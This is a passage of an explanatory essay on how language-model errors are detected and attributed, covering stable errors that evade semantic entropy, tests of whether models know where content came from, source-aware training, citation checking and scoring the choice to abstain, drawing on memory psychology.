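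The method can't detect a false answer that never changes. Ten replies of "150" have an entropy of 0, and so do ten replies of "45". In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 random samples. They scored detectors by how often a wrong answer was rated as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that didn't. It can fall below chance because some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than a perfectly stable error.

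That failure follows partly from how the errors were selected, but other detectors, including classifiers trained on the model's activations, also did worse on the stable errors. In the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while stable ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be harder to catch by sampling.

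A second model can help detect stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to their classifier, it detected more of the stable errors in every model they tested. However, these are older models, and two models that learned the same popular misconception would still make the same error.

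Tan and colleagues varied only the sampling, so paraphrasing the question might still have produced the right answer. A stable answer is therefore not necessarily a persistent error in Kim and colleagues' sense.

### Limits of the labels

Whether an error is labeled recoverable or persistent depends on which paraphrases the tester tries. In Kim and colleagues' data, when an error was recoverable, Gemma typically answered correctly on only 17 percent of paraphrases and Llama on 13 percent. If each paraphrase has an independent 13 percent chance of success, a tester who tries ten will see them all fail about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25) and wrongly call the error persistent. Trying more paraphrases can only move errors from persistent to recoverable, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit on the share that prompting can't recover.

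More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If a question asks only for the month of someone's birthday and the model picks months at random, it has a 58 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The error would then count as recoverable even though the model has not stored the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone could use word norms to estimate the effect of guessing, but the re-elicitation test has no such correction. A stricter test could require the correct answer to recur, much as Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the gradable replies to a question to be right.

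The label depends too much on which wording the tester tries first. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer the original question correctly but fail on a paraphrase. Kim and colleagues' test would find no error if it started with the original question, but the same replies would count as a recoverable error if it started with the paraphrase. An initial "I don't know" followed by a correct answer to one paraphrase also counts as a recoverable error, although the model never said anything false. The share of wordings that get a correct answer is more informative than the label alone.

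A long answer is harder to classify because it may contain both kinds of error. In a biography, the model may give a wrong birthplace that it would correct if the question were rephrased, and a wrong date that it would repeat however the question was phrased. A tester can ask about each claim separately, provided the questions do not reveal other details from the biography. This may still miss errors that arise only when the model combines several facts in one passage.

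### Choosing a remedy

For a recoverable error, it makes sense to change how the model answers before adding new material. Letting it reason first is promising, since this recovered many facts in Calderon and colleagues' study. Taking the most common answer across several paraphrases is less promising, because for a typical recoverable error the model gives the correct answer on only about one paraphrase in six or eight. Developers can also train a model to use its stored knowledge better.

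Correcting a persistent error requires outside knowledge from a document, a search or further training, and whoever supplies it should check that it contains the missing fact. Kim and colleagues recommend testing paraphrases before adding a search system, which is sensible for a developer with thousands of questions and an answer key. A user with one question and a model that can search the web will usually do better by looking up the answer straight away.

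When an answer is labeled "expressed uncertainty", the right response is to accept the "I don't know" and find a source. If the model outputs "I don't know" only when the prompt allows it, as in many of Kim and colleagues' cases, the developer should put that permission in the standing instructions and check how many correct answers are lost as a result.

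## Testing whether a model knows where its content came from

A model can answer correctly and still be wrong about where the answer came from. Suppose a user asks about the minutes of the Leeds meeting and the model mentions a flood risk. That detail may come from the minutes, the user's question, something the model wrote earlier in the conversation, or its training. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for judging where remembered content came from. They have tested it in people since the 1970s, and in 2026 researchers adapted their ideas to language models.

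### How people judge the source of a memory

Marcia Johnson's explanation of clinical confabulation draws on a theory of *reality monitoring*, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined, that she and Carol Raye published in 1981. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, described a wider framework that also covers eyewitness errors, fiction remembered as fact, and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own.

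The central claim is that memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it from what a memory contains. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news report but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. Other clues are the time and place attached to a memory, its meaning and emotional tone, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Memories of imagined events tend to keep more traces of mental work and less sensory detail, so someone unsure whether they took a pill or only thought about it might try to recall the taste of the water.

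These clues can mislead. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, describes a 1979 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues had people both look at and imagine pictures several times. When participants estimated how often they had seen each picture, those with vivid imagery were worse at separating real viewings from imagined ones. In a 1988 experiment, people could more easily tell which words a speaker had said if they had imagined the other words in their own voice instead of the speaker's. A false memory can also be detailed. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, mention a witness who described a non-existent tape recorder as small, black and in a case, with no visible antenna.

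People also guess sources from plausibility. They may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits that paper's politics, as *Source memory for advertisements* explains. Such guesses are often right, but a person can make them without remembering anything about reading the statement. A test of source monitoring therefore has to separate memory for the source from a habit of naming the more likely source.

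### Asking where instead of whether

A yes-or-no question about a detail lets people answer from familiarity alone. In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Johnson tested whether people would resist misleading information better if they had to name the source. Participants looked at a picture and then read a description of it. For half of them, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some participants then took a yes-or-no test of whether each object had been in the picture, while others had to say whether it had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither. Misled participants wrongly accepted more of the objects from the text than the control group did on the yes-or-no test, but this misinformation effect disappeared on the source test.

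Nuest points out two other possible explanations for that result. People who knew that an object came only from the text might still have answered that it was "present in the picture", and the instructions for the source test may have warned participants that some objects were only in the text. Lindsay and Johnson addressed both problems in a second experiment by asking the yes-or-no group what they *remembered seeing* and removing the hint from the source instructions. The result was the same. People apparently had information about the source but did not use it when they only had to say yes or no.

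Lindsay and Johnson tested people soon after they read the text, but a witness may testify months later. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a week's delay, and the source test still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same advantage for the source test among 128 older people.

Asking people about sources doesn't fully protect them from misinformation. In other misinformation experiments, people still attributed some suggested details to the original event, and guessing did not seem to explain it. According to *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested*, an earlier memory test helped people identify sources when every item on the later test had a single source, but could have the opposite effect when the source test was more complex. A source question also can't help someone who has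 retained no information about the source.

A user can change a prompt in the same way. If the user asks, "Do the minutes mention a flood risk?", a model can answer "yes" because the phrase is familiar from the conversation. The user could instead ask, "Does the flood risk appear in the minutes, in my messages, in both or in neither? Quote each place", and then check the quotations. A tester could ask the same questions both ways to find out whether this helps a particular model. The recombined pairs of names that GPT-4.1 often accepted would suit this test.

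### A source test for models

A model has an advantage over a witness, because its context does contain labels. Chat software marks where each turn begins and whether the user or the model wrote it. A model that still has the conversation in its context could, in principle, look up who introduced a word. The following procedure tests whether it can report this correctly:

1. Prepare 200 cue words. For a random half, supply a second word and have the model copy it, as in "bed, pillow". For the rest, leave the second word blank and have the model fill it in.
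2. Check the copies. If the user supplied "pillow" and the model wrote "blanket", it is unclear which answer about the source would be right, so score these items separately.
3. Put other material between this phase and the test, and confirm that the whole conversation still fits in the context window.
4. Show the pairs in a new random order. For each one, ask whether the user supplied the second word or the model produced it, and ask for a confidence rating from 1 to 6. Reverse the order of the two options in half of the conversations.
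5. Count the answers in a two-by-two table.

Suppose the model answers "supplied" for 90 of the 100 supplied words and for 60 of the 100 words it produced itself.

| True source | Answered "supplied" | Answered "self-generated" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Self-generated | 60 | 40 | 40% |

The model is right 65 percent of the time overall. It scores 90 percent on the words the user supplied, but it answers "supplied" for three quarters of all the words, so it would score well on those even if it couldn't remember what the user wrote.

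*Signal detection theory* measures a respondent's ability to distinguish two sources separately from any preference for one answer. It assumes that each item provides some evidence that the user supplied it. It also assumes that the strength of this evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for supplied items and one for self-generated items, and that the respondent answers "supplied" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

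d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of supplied items that the model calls "supplied", and F is the share of self-generated items that it calls "supplied". The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies, so z(0.5) is 0, the centre of the curve. Here z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77.

A d′ of 0 would mean that the model could not tell the sources apart, and a negative c means that it is biased towards answering "supplied". With the same sensitivity and no bias, this model would label about 70 percent of each kind of word correctly. If it had also called 90 of its own 100 words "supplied", it would still have scored 90 percent on the user's words, but d′ would be 0. Because z is infinite for a share of 0 or 1, testers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating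 z.

The reliability of a "supplied" answer also depends on how much of the material the user supplied. In the example, 90 of the 150 "supplied" answers are right, or 60 percent. But in a long task, the model may have written most of the text. If the user had supplied only 10 of 100 items, the same model would label 9 of them "supplied", along with 54 of its own 90, so only one in seven of its attributions to the user would be right.

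To score the confidence ratings, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Researchers call this degree of separation *metacognitive sensitivity*.

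### Six open models and their own words

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested six models that anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, which they tested at 12 and 27 billion parameters, using a standard version of each size and one trained to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, which uses only part of its network for each token. The word pairs came from 36 lists of the kind that makes people falsely remember *sleep*.

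In the first experiment, the models had to name each word's source either in the same reply as the word or two turns later. All six correctly identified all their own words, but their scores on supplied words ranged from 48 to 100 percent.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that claimed every word as its own would also get them. In the version spread over several turns, Gemma 3 12B claimed about half of the user's words. Copying errors don't explain this, since it gave the right source for only 54 percent of the supplied words it had copied correctly. In the single-reply version, it miscopied 63 percent of the supplied words but gave the right source for every word it copied correctly. Where it had replaced the user's word with its own, "self-generated" was arguably a fair answer.

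The second experiment added a delay. Each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, then judged the source of every pair in a separate block of the same conversation. In half of the conversations, the software gave the model feedback after each response on whether it was correct. The experiment included 4,800 conversations and 72,000 source judgments.

| | Correct on supplied words | Correct on own words | Average of the two |
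|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

After the delay, the models attributed the user's words more accurately than their own. Ranjan and colleagues take this as support for Johnson and Raye's theory, in which sensory and contextual detail helps people recognise what came from outside. But their signal detection analysis suggests that the difference is mostly due to bias. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to 0, meaning they could hardly tell the sources apart, and they answered "supplied" more often. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones.

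People who do this task with similar word pairs also tend to attribute imagined words to the experimenter. Unlike most of these models, though, they still judge the source correctly much more often than chance.

The models' failure is surprising because twenty word pairs make a short text, the turns have labels, and larger models almost never misidentify which words were on a list in their context. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default in Ollama, the program that ran the models, which may explain the failure. Depending on the version and the hardware, that default can be only a few thousand tokens. If Ollama dropped the earliest turns to make room, the models were answering questions about text that was no longer in their context. The result would still matter to anyone who uses the same settings, but it would not show that models make these errors when the whole conversation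 is in their context. Repeating the experiment with a longer context window would show whether missing text caused the failure.

Feedback made the models less likely to attribute their own words to the user, but it also made them worse at recognising the user's words by about the same amount, so average accuracy did not improve. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7. Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers, and its d′ fell to −0.95 in the shorter conversations, where a user would have been right more often by believing the opposite of what it said.

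After the delay, the models' confidence ratings were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the six-point scale, the models rated right answers on average 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Ratings depended far more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was correct. In the shorter conversations, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ from 2.0 to 2.3, but its metacognitive sensitivity was 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5, so it was usually more confident when it was wrong. Much of this came from a general difference in confidence between the two sources. Among supplied words alone, its confidence followed accuracy more closely with feedback than without.

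Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six models but did no better than much smaller ones. Ranjan and colleagues suggest this is because source monitoring depends on how many parameters a model uses at once rather than on its total. One model is too little evidence for this, especially as Llama 4 also differs from the others in its training.

The six models in the study included no GPT, Claude, Gemini or Chinese models. All six are now old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Reasoning could make a difference, because a model that first searches the conversation for a word and quotes the turn it came from doesn't have to rely on an impression. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. They do show that a perfect score immediately after a word appears can't replace a test after a delay.

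When the whole conversation is available, a user can avoid the problem by searching it for the word. Similarly, a user can search an agent's activity log to find where the agent got the figures in a research paper.

### Read from the document or recalled from training

Searching the conversation can't establish where a model's content came from when the same information is both in a supplied document and in the model's weights. If the document was also in the training data, the model could summarize it accurately without using the supplied copy. That summary might be identical to one based on the supplied copy, so comparing the output with the document can't show which process produced it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in the title of their paper, *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

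The difference matters when a document changes. Suppose a medical leaflet has given the same dose for ten years and the latest edition lowers it. A model that relies on its training would pass every check against the old edition, but would still give the old dose when asked what the new edition says.

Yu and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. They took the name of their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, from Johnson's work. For each of 250 short Wikipedia passages, they ran a model twice on the same request, once with the passage in the context and once without it. At selected layers of the network, they recorded the activations at the last token, h, and measured how far the passage had shifted them:

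shift = (h with passage − h without passage) · v

Here v is the direction in which these differences vary most, calculated from 100 of the passages. The dot product is a single number, the size of the shift along v. This gave 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model. A simple classifier used these numbers, along with some measures of the output, to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. Passages from before 20 March 2017 counted as seen, and passages from after 1 February 2018 as unseen.

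The results are areas under the curve, or AUCs. Here an AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen seen passage above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC across nine models |
|---|---|
| Best of three measures of how probable the model finds the passage | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Internal shifts combined with output measures | 0.71 to 0.95 |

The nine models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. The output measures, which compare the two generated texts and their token probabilities, averaged only 0.58 on their own. Leaving them out barely changed the combined result, so nearly all the useful information was in the activations. The result also held for three models when Yu and colleagues matched each seen passage with an unseen one on a similar topic. It fell to chance when they shuffled the labels, as expected.

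Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model had recalled a passage instead of reading it. The classifier learned to separate passages by whether the model had probably seen them before, and nobody labelled them by which source the model used. A model may carefully read a document it has seen before, and it may answer from memory about an unfamiliar document because it learned the same facts elsewhere. Similarly, an investigator may know that a witness was at a robbery and later read a newspaper report about it, but not know which of the two a particular detail in the testimony came from. Yu and colleagues say that their method detects prior exposure and does not certify the source of any single answer.

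It is also unclear whether the method detects exposure. All nine models came out in 2024, and their training data very probably included Wikipedia pages from after February 2018, so the models may have seen many of the "unseen" passages. The classifier could be responding to the age of a passage, which matching by topic does not rule out. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in origin between MIMIR's seen and unseen texts. But both sets come from the same collection, which removes most differences in date. The method would therefore fail on MIMIR if age had been driving the Wikipedia results, but it would also fail if these newer models had seen both sets in training.

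The comparison with and without the passage may not be essential either. When Yu and colleagues gave a classifier only the model's final-layer activations for the document itself, its average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for their own method, but it did better on both Llama models. The choice of layers also matters: Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 with 12 layers and 0.96 in a later comparison with all 32.

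To test whether a model is using a document or its training, a tester needs cases where the two disagree. The tester can take a document that the model knows well, change one detail, such as a date or a dose, and ask for that detail. If the model gives the altered value, it used the document, and if it gives the original value, it probably relied on its training. Repeating this with many documents shows how often each model uses the document for each type of question. The test also provides the labels that Yu and colleagues lacked, because a researcher could record the activations during both kinds of answer and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier would still need testing on unaltered documents, where the model may work differently because there is no conflict. Developers can also train a model to name its sources as it writes.

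## Training and equipping a model to name its sources

Young children are poor at judging where they learned something, but practice can help. Thierry and Spence (2002), in *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers’ Eyewitness Memory Performance*, showed 36 three- and four-year-olds two sets of science demonstrations by the same "Mrs. Science", one live and one on video. Three or four days later, the children watched a puppet called Billy, also live and on video, and 16 of them practised telling the two shows apart. The experimenter asked whether Billy had crowned himself king, then whether he did it in real life or on TV, and corrected any mistakes. The experimenter then asked a question that might be a trick, such as "Did you see Billy crown himself king on TV?", and the child had to explain anything wrong with it. The other 20 children practised on trick questions that did not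 involve sources.

Both groups then answered questions about Mrs. Science, whose shows had played no part in the practice.

| Question about the science shows | Correct, trained on sources | Correct, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about the source | 68% | 41% |
| Open question with no false detail | 84% | 57% |
| Open question with a false detail | 25% | 27% |

The training carried over to new events and partly to a new type of question. It failed with questions that combined details from the two shows, such as one about the size of the fish caught with a red magnet, when the fish and the magnet came from different shows. Thierry and Spence suspect that the children went along with the adult, since they remembered such details well when the question was neutral.

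Other studies had mixed results. In Thierry, Spence and Memon (2001), *Before Misinformation is Encountered*, children answered source questions without feedback. The three- and four-year-olds accepted fewer false details afterwards, but mainly because they said "I don't know" more often. In *Reducing Child Witnesses' False Reports of Misinformation from Parents*, Poole and Lindsay (2002) tested 132 children whose parents had described events that never happened. Training reduced false reports among seven- and eight-year-olds who answered direct questions, but did not help younger children. Four-year-olds may therefore need more practice or sources that are easier to tell apart. Thierry and Spence's sample was small.

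Practice of this kind helps children use source information they have already stored. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's source monitoring* (2017) deals with the earlier step of linking an event to its source while taking it in. Ordinary pretraining mostly leaves out this step.

### Why pretraining loses the source

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each token, so it doesn't reward linking a fact to its source unless the document's title or web address is part of the text. Updates from millions of other documents then change the same weights. Developers also pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time, so a news report may follow the end of a recipe in the model's context.

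### Putting document names into the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added the missing information. They built 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two stages:

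1. They continued pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted in the text.
2. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the right identifier.

The test questions came from the other half. Like the children questioned about Mrs. Science, the model had seen this material but had not been trained to name its source.

Inserting the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, worked badly. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question and its answer supply only one fact. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47 percent of the questions it answered correctly. The repetition lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They also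 got reasonable results without this repetition by inserting the identifier once and training the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it.

The researchers also had to stop the model from using one document as context for another packed with it, because otherwise it linked identifiers to the wrong facts. They had to show it each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

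The second stage trains the model to produce the answer first and the identifier second:

P(answer, identifier | question) = P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

The model therefore produces an identifier that fits an answer it has already given. In this experiment each fact appeared in only one document, so the identifier that fits also points to the true origin. On the web, hundreds of pages may repeat a fact, and a model could cite a page that supports its answer but had little to do with how the model learned the fact.

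Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, applied the idea to real documents, using titles as identifiers. Their "active indexing" method adds two kinds of synthetic text to pretraining. The first consists of questions about the contents of a document identified by its title. The second consists of questions that draw on several documents, along with answers that give a title after each statement. Together, the synthetic text was seven times as long as the original documents.

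The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 7B's citations that were correct. All three versions of the model were trained to cite, and they differed only in the pretraining before that step.

| Source of the questions | No extra pretraining | Titles added to documents | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
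| Invented documents, new to the model | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Models need the least help naming Wikipedia articles because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, so they can often guess it. Repeating the title after each fact worked on Khalifa and colleagues' uniform biographies but reached only 2.5 percent on the invented documents.

Even with active indexing, about 70 percent of the citations were wrong. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because for the last two rows Huang and colleagues accepted only one document per question, even if another also supported the answer. The software also restricted citations to titles that exist, so the model could not invent references but could still cite the wrong ones. Results improved with larger models and with more synthetic text, and were still improving when that text reached 16 times the length of the originals.

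Memorising a document's title is much easier than citing it for an answer. In a separate test on the invented documents, a model that had simply seen them many times named the right title for 75 percent of complete documents, but for only 6 percent of its own answers. With active indexing, the figures were 95 and 54 percent.

### Searching first and checking the citations

A model that searches before it answers has the sources in its context, with labels. A developer can then set up a procedure like this:

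1. Search software retrieves documents and numbers them.
2. The model writes an answer and follows each claim with a document number and an exact quotation.
3. A program looks for each quotation in the numbered document and rejects any that it doesn't find.
4. A second model, or a person, reads the passage and judges whether it supports the claim.

The third step is almost foolproof, but it shows only that the words are in the document. The fourth step requires judgement and can go wrong.

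Developers can train models for parts of this work. *C²-Cite* (2026) trains a model to make its citation marks point to the right retrieved document. During training, the method compares the model's internal representation of a mark with those of all the available marks, and adjusts the model so that the correct one matches best. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, using 7,607 examples from computer science, to find the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage with search tools. The author's choice is a convenient answer key, although another paper may support the same sentence equally well.

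Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested how well citations stand up when a checker reads the full source. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions that another model writes. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and the checker works in four stages:

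1. A model splits the response into single claims, each with its reference.
2. It searches the web for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The software downloads web pages and PDFs and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.
4. A model decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

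Two postgraduates spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims to test the checking program. The program agreed with their joint verdict on 97 percent of the references and 88 percent of the judgements about content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5 and 92.5 percent, respectively. An older checker that reads only search-result snippets agreed with them on 82 percent of the content judgements.

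The results below are for the research questions. A claim can fail both tests.

| Model | Reference wrong or missing | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the minimum share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them, about 45 percent for GPT-5.2 with search and 22 percent for Opus 4.5. One response cited the real paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDFs from the links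 they found.

Across all four subjects, the hallucination rate with search was 30.2 percent for Opus 4.5 and 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2. Search didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its rate was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it. Both models are now about a year old, and Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model miscites a source in everyday use. But they do show why a working link is weak evidence for the sentence that cites it.

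### Marking claims as read, recalled or inferred

A model can also label each claim as *read* in the context, *recalled* from training or *inferred* from other claims. If the labels are accurate, a reader could use them to decide which sentences to check and how.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models choose between the first two labels. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They then asked the model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. In most conditions, at least 92 percent of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected label.

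Afendulev and colleagues then looked for what the label was based on. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later steps use. After the answer, the researchers removed or replaced the stored results for the document. The label never changed, so the model had not worked it out by comparing the answer with the document again. They also took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every time, the label changed to match the run they had copied from.

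The label therefore depends on a trace the model leaves while answering. This is better than guessing afterwards from what seems plausible, but the trace may record only that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it. If the document says that Paris is the capital of France, the expected label is "context" even for a model that would have answered "Paris" without it. The conversations were shorter than 300 tokens, and the source question came straight after the answer. Ranjan and colleagues found that most of their models could hardly tell sources apart after a delay, so requesting labels sentence by sentence is probably safer than requesting them at the end of a long task. The experiment did not include inferred claims.

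Suppose a user supplies the minutes of the March board meeting and asks when the Leeds office could open. The model replies:

> The board has put off its decision on Leeds until 12 June (read: minutes, item 4, "Leeds: decision deferred to 12 June"). Fitting out an office of this size usually takes about four months (recalled). The office is therefore unlikely to open before mid-October (inferred from the first two sentences).

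Each sentence needs two checks, one for the claim and one for the label.

| Label | Is the claim right? | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find the quotation in item 4 and see whether it supports the sentence. | Change the date in a copy of the minutes, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the answer changes. |
| Recalled | Look up fit-out times in a reliable source. | Search the minutes for a fit-out time, then ask again without the minutes. |
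| Inferred | Check the reasoning: four months after 12 June is 12 October. | Search the minutes for an opening date, then change one premise and see whether the conclusion changes. |

The third sentence also assumes that the board will approve the site and that work will start the same day. A faithful report would state both assumptions.

Most readers will skip the checks in the last column because they take time. A wrong "read" label is worse than a wrong "recalled" label because it can persuade someone not to check at all, rather than just leading to an unnecessary search. Requiring a quotation for every "read" claim lets a program catch many of the wrong "read" labels.

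### Citations that pass the checks

A citation can support a claim and still misrepresent where the claim came from. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a source. If the answer is a popular misconception, such as the story that Einstein failed mathematics, the search will find many pages that agree. A citation added afterwards may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a source backs the claim, but it doesn't justify the statement "I looked it up". Searching first doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the source either, because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, a model may retrieve a document and then answer from its weights.

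Removing the document and asking again can reveal this. ContextCite, a 2024 method that Afendulev and colleagues describe, gives a more detailed result by removing different parts of the context and fitting a simple linear model to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer.

A citation can also be accurate and still lead to a false answer. When Afendulev and colleagues supplied a document containing a false fact, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", the models usually gave the false answer and correctly named the document as its source. Because this is a faithful report of a bad document, a program that compares quotations won't detect the error. Someone still has to check who wrote the document, when they wrote it, and whether an independent source supports it.

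### What children's training offers model developers

Like Thierry and Spence, Khalifa and colleagues gave practice with the right answers on one set of material and tested on another. But the children Thierry and Spence trained needed only about five practice questions, presumably because they already remembered where they had seen most of the events. When Huang and colleagues gave a model only citation practice, it named the right scientific paper 0.6 percent of the time. If pretraining never linked a fact to its source, practice can't retrieve that link, so developers have to create it with extra training text or supply the source from outside the model.

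Giving a model the source usually works better than having it cite from memory. When Huang and colleagues varied the quality of the search results, citations to retrieved documents were better than citations from memory if the results were good, and worse if they were poor. Combining the two methods generally worked best. Citation from memory is therefore most useful as a fallback and as a pointer to a document someone can open. For text in the context, an exact search can replace the judgement that children have to learn, which depends on how a memory seems.

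None of the researchers trained a model to reject the false statement in a trick question about a source, such as "Since item 4 of the minutes approves the Leeds site, when can we move in?" The children's training did not help with questions that took a false detail for granted, so a developer who trains a model to cite should test it on such questions separately.

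## Scoring and training the choice to answer or abstain

A model with neither a document nor a stored fact to draw on can still report faithfully by saying it doesn't know. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score that reply in training and testing. Psychologists faced a similar problem in scoring witnesses, who can improve their accuracy by staying silent.

### How people decide what to report

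*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes the decision in four steps. A person retrieves a candidate answer, assesses how likely it is to be right, compares that assessment with a criterion, and reports the answer or withholds it. The criterion can change with the stakes, so people may tell a friend something they would not say in court.

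Forced report removes the last two steps, because people have to answer every question. In *free report*, they may decline. Koriat and Goldsmith found that this freedom makes people's answers substantially more accurate but generally reduces how many they get right. They say the size of both effects depends on how strong an incentive people have to be accurate and how well they can monitor their own answers.

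Suppose a witness has a best guess for each of 20 questions about a robbery. Ten of the guesses have a 90 percent chance of being right, and the other ten have a 30 percent chance. In forced report, the witness gets about 12 right, an accuracy of 60 percent. With a criterion of 50 percent, the witness gives only the ten stronger guesses and gets nine right, which raises accuracy to 90 percent but yields three fewer right answers. A witness who couldn't tell the two kinds of guess apart, and withheld ten at random, would get six of the remaining ten right, half as many as in forced report and still 60 percent accuracy.

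A stronger incentive to be accurate raises the criterion. With a criterion of 95 percent, even the first witness would say nothing, making no errors but giving the police no information. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many questions the witness answered.

### Choosing a less precise answer

People can also avoid errors by being vague. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied how people choose an answer's *grain size*, or how precise or coarse it is. A person who is asked when a company opened might give "1987" a 30 percent chance of being right, "the late 1980s" 80 percent and "the twentieth century" 99 percent. In their model, people give the most precise answer that passes their confidence criterion. With a criterion of 75 percent, this person would say "the late 1980s".

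With a criterion of 95 percent, the same rule produces "the twentieth century", which is true but hardly informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second criterion, a minimum level of informativeness. Sometimes no answer meets both criteria, and the person has to give a doubtful answer, give a vague one or abstain.

A user can ask a model for the most precise answer it is at least 90 percent sure of, and add that a range or "I don't know" is acceptable. This helps only if the model has partial knowledge. It may know the decade of a treaty but not the year, whereas a model that has never seen Adam Kalai's birthday can't reliably name even the season. A tester needs to decide beforehand how precise an answer has to be. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by answering every question about dates with a century.

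Some scoring rules discourage coarse answers. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), includes a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks "25" as partially correct, but the main score gives it no more credit than "I don't know", even though many users would find the rounded figure useful.

### A scoring rule with a threshold

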